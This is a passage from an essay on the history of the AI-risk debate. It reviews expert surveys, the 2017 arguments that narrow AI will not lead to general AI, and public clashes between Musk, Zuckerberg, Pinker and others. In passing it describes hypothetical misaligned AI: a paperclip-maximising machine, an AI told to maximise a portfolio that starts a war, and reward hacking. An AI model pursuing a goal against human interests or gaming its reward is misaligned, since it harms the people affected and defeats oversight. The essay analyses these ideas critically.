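The surveys' questions about priorities avoid some of this difficulty, because nobody has to invent a small number. The 2023 survey summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Fifty-five per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, to a large extent or almost entirely. It seems that a typical researcher saw a real chance of disaster but also thought that most people who worried about the future of AI were confused.

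### Surveys that asked something else

Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, ran their own survey in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Thirty-six per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among women, 46 per cent agreed.

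One person may call a 1 per cent chance "plausible" and another may use the word only for a 30 per cent chance, so the 36 per cent is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Some respondents complained that the comparison with nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others objected that machines do not make decisions, since people choose the data and decide where to use the system.

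Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. The respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues believed existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent believed this. This overestimate is a reason to distrust anyone, on either side, who reports what most researchers think based on the researchers they know.

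AAAI (2025) also asked about scale, in a survey for a report on the future of AI research. The panel that produced the report included Etzioni, Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz. About a fifth of the survey's 475 respondents were students. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a finding about large language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

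The result concerns scaling as a method and doesn't show when respondents expected general AI. Someone who expected one new idea to produce it within five years could have given the same answer as someone who thought it would never arrive. Doubt about scaling also doesn't imply a lack of concern, since TechSpot reported that Russell himself criticised the vast investment in it. When AAAI asked about priorities, 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general AI directly.

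For the largest survey, a team at University College London wrote in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent, less than hype or the public's failure to understand AI.

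Karanam, one of the team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The survey question cannot support that conclusion, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still give extinction a 5 per cent chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, false information caused the most concern of the eleven dangers listed, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still at least 5 per cent.

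The 3.4 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) were separate categories. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. But the same approach would also combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers. The UCL survey is good evidence that most researchers, when nobody prompts them, think first about what people will do with AI. It does not show that policymakers should work on present risks instead of speculating about future ones, as the team recommends.

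Each side also counted the UCL response rate differently. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6 per cent, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Grace puts it at 4 per cent, based on the 4,260 whose answers the UCL team used, in a comparison that favours her own survey. About 5 per cent of those invited finished the questionnaire. More than nine in ten did not take part, so it is hard to know whether the rest of the field would have answered the same way.

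Even so, 51 per cent of the UCL respondents agreed that general AI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The survey did not define the term. Those who thought general AI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or control (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent) and much less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent compared with 10 per cent).

### Whether people who build AI can forecast it

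All these surveys rest on the assumption that AI researchers' opinions deserve special weight, even on matters outside their work, such as future investment or how governments and armies would behave. The 2025 survey of 111 experts found that many researchers have not studied the arguments about risk. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

The experts' dates have shifted considerably. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned people who had also answered in 2016. Over those three years, the group's date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, as the public discovered ChatGPT, the AI Impacts date moved 13 years earlier. People should change their forecasts in response to new evidence, but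 shifts this large suggest that the earlier dates were a weak basis for policy.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, was 0.38 per cent. It is not obvious which group's forecast is more reliable, because superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record on extinction. Forecasts of the pace of AI can already be checked against results. The writer Benjamin Todd scored recent ones in 2026 and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, though both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

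The surveys are more useful for testing claims about researchers' opinions. In 2016 most AI researchers did think general AI was decades away, as the professional societies and the White House said, but more than a few of them saw a serious danger in it. Grace says a main reason for running the surveys was that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true.

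Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that Etzioni had not asked them to justify their predictions. Readers therefore could not tell whether a Fellow who answered "never" had a good argument, or any argument, that machines like AlphaGo could not lead to general intelligence.

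## 2017: The technical argument that narrow successes do not lead to general AI

In February 2017, Communications of the ACM ran two consecutive articles that made this kind of argument against the fear of superintelligence. Alan Bundy, who praised the White House report the same year, wrote one. Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin, from the philosophy and linguistics department at the University of Gothenburg, wrote the other. The professional societies had mostly reported what experts believed, whereas Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin gave their reasons, so their articles are a good place to test the argument from narrowness.

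None of them set it out as a list, but to get from the machines of 2017 to the conclusion that catastrophe could wait, a sceptic needed four claims:

1. Existing AI systems are narrow.
2. Only a system with general ability could cause a catastrophe.
3. Progress on narrow tasks does not lead to general ability, or will do so only after decades.
4. A danger that distant needs no preparation now.

### Existing systems are narrow

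Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, described four famous machines. Deep Blue played chess. Boss, a self-driving car built by Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a Pentagon competition for driving in city traffic in 2007. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Boss could not play chess, Watson could not drive, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo needed a person to move their pieces. IBM was adapting Watson for hospitals, drug companies and talking toys, but Bundy expected each version to be as narrow as the original.

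He thought people misread such machines because they imagined intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, with each animal species at its own level and AI gradually passing them. Following the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, he preferred to think of intelligence as a space with many dimensions. An AI system is at a point in that space where no animal has ever been, very high on one dimension and at zero on most of the others.

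Brooks (2017), the roboticist who had served on the AI100 panel, explained the same mistake with a photograph. If a stranger tells us that a picture shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby could join in. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions. Brooks said that people see a machine perform one task and assume it has the competence a person would need to do it. Ordinary verbs such as "play" and "learn" encourage this assumption. AlphaGo, for example, could not adapt to a small change in the rules of Go, although a good human player can.

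Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) described how a program can give right answers without having the skill being tested. Deep-learning systems often pick up statistical associations that happen to go with the correct answers in their training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. By 2021 the best programs outscored people on tests with names like the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and journalists reported that computers read better than humans. Mitchell objected that such tests covered only a very limited version of reading and that programs could do well on many of them by taking shortcuts.

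These points about the machines were true, but they did little to show that Bostrom was wrong. In an earlier post, Brooks had blamed the worry about AI on a failure to distinguish real advances in one part of the field from the enormous task of building a sentient machine with a will of its own. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom ran an institute that studied technology on a timescale of centuries, and would hardly stop caring about an important invention because it was fifty years away. Bensinger wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. The worried camp already accepted that existing AI was narrow, so the sceptics needed a different argument.

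### Only a general system could cause a catastrophe

Bundy thought the real danger came from machines that were too dumb. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range, and a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation it could not handle. People who had watched a machine beat a champion would trust it with things it could not do. He wanted designers to be responsible for giving each system a model of its own limits, so that it could warn users when a task was beyond those limits. He wrote that dumb machines threatened individual people but not humanity.

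Later in the same article, however, he argued that a dumb machine could threaten humanity. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and lasers would destroy the missiles from space. The lasers would have to fire within seconds, so there would be no time for a person to approve the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that set off the war the system was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, and only the people in charge had prevented retaliation. When Bundy and some Edinburgh colleagues met British defence scientists working on the project, the scientists admitted that they agreed.

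This is a counterexample to the claim that a catastrophe requires general ability. A warning system that cannot tell geese from missiles has very little intelligence of any kind, but it would have been dangerous because it controlled weapons and nobody had time to overrule it. Later critics of extinction talk have also conceded the point. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for instance, acknowledges that misuse of AI short of superintelligence could cause deaths on a massive scale.

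Bundy could repair the claim by narrowing it: perhaps only a general system could defeat people who were actively trying to stop it. That is more plausible, because outwitting opponents takes knowledge of many things, including the opponents. It also leaves out the missile case, where people create the danger by handing over control and can remove it by taking control back. But the narrower claim no longer supports the conclusion that AI catastrophe deserves little attention now, because simple machines in charge of terrible weapons would still deserve it. Bundy himself had paid attention to such machines in the 1980s.

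Brooks and Mitchell went further and doubted that even a general system would be dangerous in the way Bostrom described. Brooks thought Bostrom's brilliant machine whose only goal was making paperclips could not exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. Mitchell argued from psychology and neuroscience that human reasoning seems to depend on emotion, common sense and having a body, and she knew of no evidence that "pure rationality" could exist apart from them. She thought Bostrom and Russell had imagined a machine with superhuman intelligence but no basic common sense, and it was not clear to her that anyone could separate the two.

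In the 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell replied to Brooks that the machine may well know that it is causing problems. But if its designers left something that people value out of its goal, the machine has no reason to treat the loss as a problem. Becoming a better driver does not make a self-driving car start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Russell is right that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. People who exploit tax loopholes, for example, usually understand what the legislators intended.

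Mitchell's objection is harder to answer, since nobody had built a machine that could test it. But her evidence was about human beings, and sceptics had pointed out for years that abilities combine very differently in machines. A program could beat the best Go players in the world even though it had no concept of a game. If abilities that always go together in people can be so completely separate in a machine, it is risky to assume that a highly competent machine will also have human values.

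### Narrow progress does not lead to general ability

Mitchell describes the belief that narrow successes lead to general AI as a fallacy. A magazine recalled that people had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and others called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this belief the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense, the vast everyday knowledge that people use without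 noticing it.

Mitchell mainly argues against overconfidence, and many of the people she quotes were promoting AI rather than warning about it. She criticises Andrew Ng, a sceptic about superintelligence, for writing in 2016 that machines could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

As the monkey example shows, an impressive result may lead nowhere. But we know that climbing trees will not get anyone to the moon because we know what a moon landing requires, and nobody had comparable knowledge about general intelligence. Mitchell acknowledges that in 2021 AI researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. GPT-3 could therefore have been either a dead end or an early step toward general AI. In hindsight it was a poor example, because within two years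 OpenAI had turned its successor into ChatGPT.

Bundy considers building a general system from narrow ones with a "Big Switch", a program that sends each task to whichever specialised system can handle it. He reports that most researchers thought this inadequate, because people routinely combine several mental processes on a single task. Brooks's photograph provides an example, since a machine asked whether today's weather is suitable for Frisbee has to connect information about the weather with information about the game. A switch could pass the question to the weather program or to the image labeller, but neither would have enough information to answer it.

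Bundy was probably right about the switch, but rejecting it rules out only assembling a general system from finished products. He hardly considers the alternative of training a single system on a much wider range of material.

Myriam Abramson, a reader in Virginia, wrote to the magazine's letters page that it was unfair to reduce the whole field to four machines. She pointed to deep learning's success in vision and speech, and to a DeepMind game-playing program that saw the board and moved the pieces itself. She argued that designers had made the four machines narrow on purpose, so their narrowness did not show that smart machines were no threat. Bundy replied that the machines were also narrow because nobody had yet achieved general AI. He added that Abramson was doing what he had warned against, extrapolating from spectacular success in one area to success everywhere else.

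He was right that her examples were narrow too. But a team that wants to win a quiz show will build a quiz machine whether general AI is ten years away or a thousand, so four prize-winning machines are weak evidence of how far away it is. The methods behind them are better evidence. For example, DeepMind had used one learning method on dozens of Atari video games, although the program had to learn each game separately.

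Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, did examine the methods. They pointed out that almost all the recent advances relied on supervised learning, in which a program trains on many examples that come with the right answers, such as labelled photographs. Most of the world's data has no labels, so a general learner would have to manage without them, and researchers had not solved that problem. The advances were also in specialised tasks, not in learning that requires complex reasoning. None of the programs could improve itself in the repeating cycle that I. J. Good had imagined.

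They were equally doubtful about copying the brain. Scientists had mapped essentially all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system but understood little about how its simple brain works. Brooks cited the same worm, which has 302 neurons, compared with about 100 billion in a human brain. After hundreds of people had studied the worm for some thirty years, a project to simulate it was not yet half finished.

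Dubhashi and Lappin named specific obstacles, so anyone could check later whether they remained. One of these, the need for labelled data, did not last long. By 2021 Mitchell was listing self-supervised learning, in which a program learns by predicting parts of its own data, among the hottest areas of research. Brooks offered an even clearer test when he wrote in 2017 that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student who had spent a month in a first programming course. Language models have since passed that test.

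Dubhashi, Lappin and Brooks all rejected the idea that AI was improving exponentially, as computer chips had done. Brooks recalled a chart he once used to impress research sponsors, which showed the storage in a $400 iPod doubling every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate an iPod in 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best one held 128, because customers stopped wanting more once their whole music collection fitted. Brooks saw deep learning as an isolated event that had taken thirty years to prepare and that no one saw coming. Dubhashi and Lappin similarly wrote that progress came in irregular and often unanticipated spurts.

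This is a good objection to Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on exponential trends and expected machines to pass for human in conversation by about 2029. It also applies to anyone who was sure that general AI would take many decades, since an unexpected spurt of progress could come early. In his earlier post, Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He then told everyone to relax, because with spectacular luck the next thirty years might produce a machine with the intentions of a lizard. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, commented under the post that the study's lesson was to avoid confident predictions in either direction. Bensinger compared this to powered flight. A well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly within sixty years, but no reason to be certain that it would take centuries.

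Dubhashi and Lappin had criticised a book on emerging technologies by Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg. Häggström (2017) thought they had misplaced the burden of proof. All three agreed that superintelligence was possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether humans could build it by 2100. By Häggström's account, his colleagues assumed that it was out of reach until someone built one, as a person might assume that all swans are white until someone finds a black one. He said they dismissed any contrary evidence as "mere logical possibility". Häggström pointed out that someone with the opposite prejudice could just as easily assume that superintelligence was on its way until sceptics proved that some obstacle was insurmountable. He thought that neither hypothesis should be presumed true at the outset.

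The argument continued on Facebook, where someone asked Dubhashi whether even a fairly small risk might deserve attention when humanity's survival was at stake. He answered sarcastically that they had not considered the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world either. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that such a black hole was extremely unlikely, but nobody had published anything comparable about AI.

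Häggström was reporting remarks by his opponents, Dubhashi and Lappin, and their printed article gives more reasons than his account suggests. But he had found its weakest point. They called the probability of superintelligence "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". Their evidence about supervised learning suggested that superintelligence was unlikely within a few years, but it could not show that the probability was tiny over the rest of the century, because nobody knew which methods researchers would be using in later decades.

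Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, tried to avoid questions of timing. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in April 2017, he took the idea that intelligence has many dimensions much further than Bundy had. He argued that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, so intelligence has no single scale with squirrels below people and superhuman machines above. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind could never outperform specialised ones at their own tasks. He noted that after two hundred years of industry, there is still no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

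Russell answered with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees survive only because people allow them to, and Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions does not change that. To threaten people, a machine would therefore only need to be better than them at whatever gives one species power over another, not at everything.

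This refutes Kelly but not Bundy, who used the many dimensions of intelligence to argue that a gain in one ability need not carry over to others. The example of the chimpanzees is irrelevant to that argument.

Bundy also predicted that people would not build general machines even once they understood human thought. He borrowed a comparison from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of AI. We understand how birds fly, but nobody builds ever more exact artificial birds, because they would be exorbitantly expensive and aeroplanes already meet the need. He expected AI to develop into a zoo of varied machines, each as intelligent as its job required. This was a forecast about what customers would pay for, and it was obviously open to doubt, because a machine that could learn any job would spare companies the expense of developing a new one for each. DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to build such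 a machine when Bundy's article appeared.

### A distant danger can wait

Many sceptics relied on arguments about timing. Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (2015) lists nine replies he wrote to critics and labels six of them as being about timelines.

One of the six was to Ng, who supplied the most famous version. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview that appears as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now people might be dying of pollution in a crowded Martian colony, and others might ask how he could fail to care, but that it was not yet productive to work on the problem.

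Ng used the overpopulation comparison for years. The Future of Life Institute reported that at a machine learning conference in late 2015 he changed the location to Alpha Centauri. The next March, according to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. He later told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that machines might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if they ever did, though sentience was not what worried Russell or Bostrom.

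The joke works because it combines two reasons for waiting: the problem is far away, and nobody would know how to begin.

Russell replied to the first. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, people would start work on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not say in advance how long the work would take. Muehlhauser had made the same argument in 2014.

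Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading. It is funny partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He instead compared AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

The asteroid is also an imperfect comparison, because astronomers would know its size, path and date of impact, which would give engineers something definite to work on. Ng's other reason for waiting was that he did not know how to work on the AI problem productively.

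That reason had already weakened by 2016, when Bostrom sent the White House his list of research problems and Dario Amodei and colleagues published a similar list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Yudkowsky cites that paper in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) as evidence that useful work was possible. Dubhashi and Lappin also cite it approvingly for grounding its concerns in real machine learning research. They contrast it with speculation about superintelligence, but several of its problems, such as reward hacking, were also on Bostrom's list.

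Brooks gave a better reason for waiting: there would be plenty of warning. He expected merely annoying machines to come first, then grumpy ones, then more belligerent ones, all long before any machine wanted to get rid of people. People would adapt along the way, unlike in films, where a superintelligent machine suddenly appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He also thought that the physical world would change very slowly. Factories still ran on controllers that imitated the electrical relays of the 1960s, and while he was writing he found that Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them.

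His evidence about factories is convincing, but he notes in the same passage that companies like Facebook can release new software almost hourly. AI is software too, so a machine that did its damage through computer networks would not have to wait for anyone to rewire a factory.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond to the warnings. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky attributed this to people in a group looking to one another to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed. A fire alarm solves this because everyone learns at once that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argued that general AI would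 have no such alarm, and that anyone who proposed to wait should be able to say what they were waiting for and what they would do when it happened.

How people react to smoke in a waiting room is weak evidence of how governments respond to a technology. Nor had all sceptics failed his test. In 2016 the White House council had named three milestones to watch for, but Bundy, Ng and Brooks named no event that would persuade them it was time to begin.

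### Which claims were bets

Anyone could examine the AI systems of 2017 to check whether they were narrow, but whether narrow progress would produce general ability within a few decades depended on research that nobody had yet done. Bundy expected the latest wave of enthusiasm to disappoint because he had lived through too many earlier ones. His prediction was reasonable at the time, and he was careful to say that general AI was possible in principle.

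Other parts of the argument were conceptual. Mitchell was right that a better narrow machine is not necessarily a step towards a general one, and Kelly was right that intelligence has many dimensions. But neither point gives a date or a probability, so they could not make the bet any safer. The claim that only general ability could cause a catastrophe is false under any ordinary meaning of "catastrophe", as Bundy's example of missile defence shows. It might seem true by definition to someone who pictures a catastrophe as a machine outwitting humanity.

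Even if general AI was eighty years away, it does not follow that nobody needed to prepare. Whether to prepare also depends on how long the safety work would take, what it would cost and whether anyone could usefully start. AlphaGo's inability to drive a car does not help answer any of those questions.

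## 2017 to 2020: Executives and public intellectuals argue over who understands AI

Bundy and his fellow sceptics gave their reasons at length in a magazine for computer scientists, but most people heard about the dispute through shorter, ruder exchanges between well-known people, usually with Elon Musk on one side. In three of these exchanges, between 2017 and 2020, the participants said much more about whether the other man understood AI than about machines.

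### Zuckerberg and Musk

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* quotes several researchers who responded within days. David Ha of Google attacked the idea that Musk must understand AI because his companies gave him access to the newest systems. Ha wrote that he had such access too and was "not impressed at all". But Ha's access was no better a credential than Musk's, since neither man could learn much about the AI of 2047 by seeing the best systems of 2017.

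Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed AAAI, pointed out that the 2016 White House report did not share Musk's worries about superintelligence. The report had discussed those worries and set them aside, partly because of what it called the consensus of experts. Kambhampati was therefore supporting the researchers' opinion with a document that relied on that same opinion.

In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, said the problem did not need immediate attention because most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected machines as smart as people to take at least another fifty years. He added that he was not too worried about superintelligence either, because a healthy community of researchers was working to make it safe. If he was relying on their work, then the problem already needed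 some people's attention.

In a live video on 23 July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible". According to Ladders, a careers site, he said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick, and that he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience".

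Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes one such conversation, a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014 where Zuckerberg, two of his AI researchers and two other executives tried and failed to convince Musk that he was wrong.

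That evening Zuckerberg posted again about the promise of AI and mentioned a Facebook paper that had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was not so limited.

Neither man used the words "narrow" or "general", and Musk's tweet contained no claim about machines. The distinction would have helped Musk, because Zuckerberg spoke of AI as one thing that a person must be for or against, and someone can want software that detects tumours and still fear a machine that can do everything. Zuckerberg could have made the better argument that the regulation Musk wanted might delay the tumour software if politicians wrote it with superintelligence in mind, but he would have had to discuss particular rules.

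Vanian counts the machine learning professor Pedro Domingos among the experts who shared Zuckerberg's beliefs. But Domingos spoke before Zuckerberg's broadcast, in response to Musk's speech to the governors. He told Wired that "many of us have tried to educate" Musk about the real and imaginary dangers of AI, without success. Domingos and Musk both assumed that anyone who heard the explanation and still disagreed must not have understood it.

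Domingos had contributory expertise in machine learning because he did the research himself, while Musk and Zuckerberg paid others to do it. Both had probably picked up some interactional expertise from their employees, but the prize-winning paper was evidence of the Facebook researchers' skill rather than Zuckerberg's. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) objected that Musk's expertise was "in engineering, not computer science", and that he was not an expert on the future of AI. This was fair, but by the same standard Zuckerberg was not an expert on it either.

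A few hours after Musk's tweet, Andrew Ng told a business audience that, "as an AI insider" who had built and shipped many products, he saw no clear path for AI to surpass human-level intelligence. Zerega, the editor of VentureBeat, introduced him as "a voice of reason". Ng's experience was good evidence that nobody had a path in 2017, but it was not good evidence of how soon someone would find one.

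### Pinker and Musk

In February 2018, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*, a book about human progress with a chapter on threats to human existence, which he thought people exaggerated. On a podcast that month he compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, the computer fault that was supposed to cause chaos in 2000. Schilling (2018), in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future*, quotes his remarks about Musk. Pinker said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would "stop building those self-driving cars", which would be the first advanced AI people saw. He called Musk a hypocrite for warning about AI while being its "most energetic purveyor".

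On 27 February Musk tweeted that humanity was "in deep trouble" if "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI.

AAAI's committee had told the White House in 2016 that people feared superintelligence because they mistook narrow successes for general intelligence. Musk used the same distinction to defend a warning, accusing Pinker of taking the good behaviour of a narrow machine as a reason not to fear a general one. Remarks about credentials had earlier been aimed at people who gave such warnings, but Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, aimed them at Pinker, calling his comment "deeply silly" and noting that he was a psychologist and linguist, "not a technologist".

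Musk was right to distinguish cars from general AI. A car that stays off the pavement is no evidence of what a general AI would do, and a person can consistently build such cars while fearing general AI. Pinker's charge of hypocrisy would have been stronger if he had mentioned OpenAI. According to Metz, Musk had helped create it with the explicit goal of building superintelligence, with safeguards to keep it under control. Musk could have replied that someone careful had to build superintelligence first, but he could not have defended OpenAI by saying it was building only narrow AI.

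Musk explained the difference poorly. He wrote that general AI "literally" had a million times more computing power, although no general AI existed to measure, and that it had an "open-ended utility function", meaning that its goals had no fixed limit. Yet in one of his favourite examples, which Vanian retells, a hedge fund tells an AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI buys shares in arms manufacturers, bets against consumer companies and starts a war. Its goal is as specific as a self-driving car's. It is dangerous because it has so many ways of pursuing that goal. Schilling, who teaches management, explained Musk's tweet by saying that narrow programs cannot change their objectives, but Bostrom's paperclip machine never changes its objective either. Bostrom was worried about machines that combine a narrow purpose with broad abilities.

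Musk was also wrong about Pinker, who knew the distinction and rejected it. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book, Pinker describes each existing system as an "idiot savant", citing a captioning program that labelled a plane about to crash as parked on the tarmac. He calls general AI "barely coherent". In his view, intelligence is a collection of devices for solving particular problems, and knowledge comes from investigating the world one subject at a time, so no machine could become omniscient by running faster. He repeated this in response to Musk's objection in an interview that C C reposted in *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*. He added that a system that turned people into paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no sophisticated society would build it and give it power.

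Pinker's theory that the mind is a collection of devices is a serious one from his own field, and it is a good argument against a machine that knows everything. But people run companies and armies with such a collection, and a machine with a better one would not need to be omniscient to be dangerous. In February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Pinker was still calling the idea of general AI incoherent. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Will ChatGPT replace human writers* (2023) that it made no more sense than a "general machine". But an ordinary computer is a general machine in one important sense, since it can run any program that fits in its memory.

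Pinker's argument was weaker outside psychology. He wrote that as far as he knew there were no projects to build a general AI, but DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build one. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) had recently covered the field in 99 pages. The mistake matters because Pinker's advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer was "Don't build one". He also quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. Pinker took this to show that ordinary engineering would make AI safe, but Russell had been saying since 2014 that AI lacked the technical framework to ensure safety.

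Pinker also questioned the motives of Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk and had attacked his book. In a January 2019 email, printed in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning people about AI, so a book that dismissed the threat endangered that career. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings were right.

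A few weeks after the exchange with Musk, the argument continued at a private conference that Amazon held in Palm Springs. Metz obtained a recording. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris said that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Rodney Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni then criticised Harris from the stage for three minutes. He said that today's systems were too limited to justify so much worry, and that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He called their view "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

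Etzioni had reason to know better. In January 2017 he had attended a meeting at Asilomar with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, where eight members of a nine-person panel said that superintelligence was possible. Musk, the last to speak, said no, and the audience laughed. Not everyone who thinks superintelligence is possible worries about it, but Hassabis, who ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories, wanted preparations to begin.

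### LeCun and Zador on the desire to dominate

Yann LeCun of Facebook had usually answered the warnings by saying the danger was distant. In April 2017 he said researchers were "still quite far" from general AI (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In September 2019 he and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made a different argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American.

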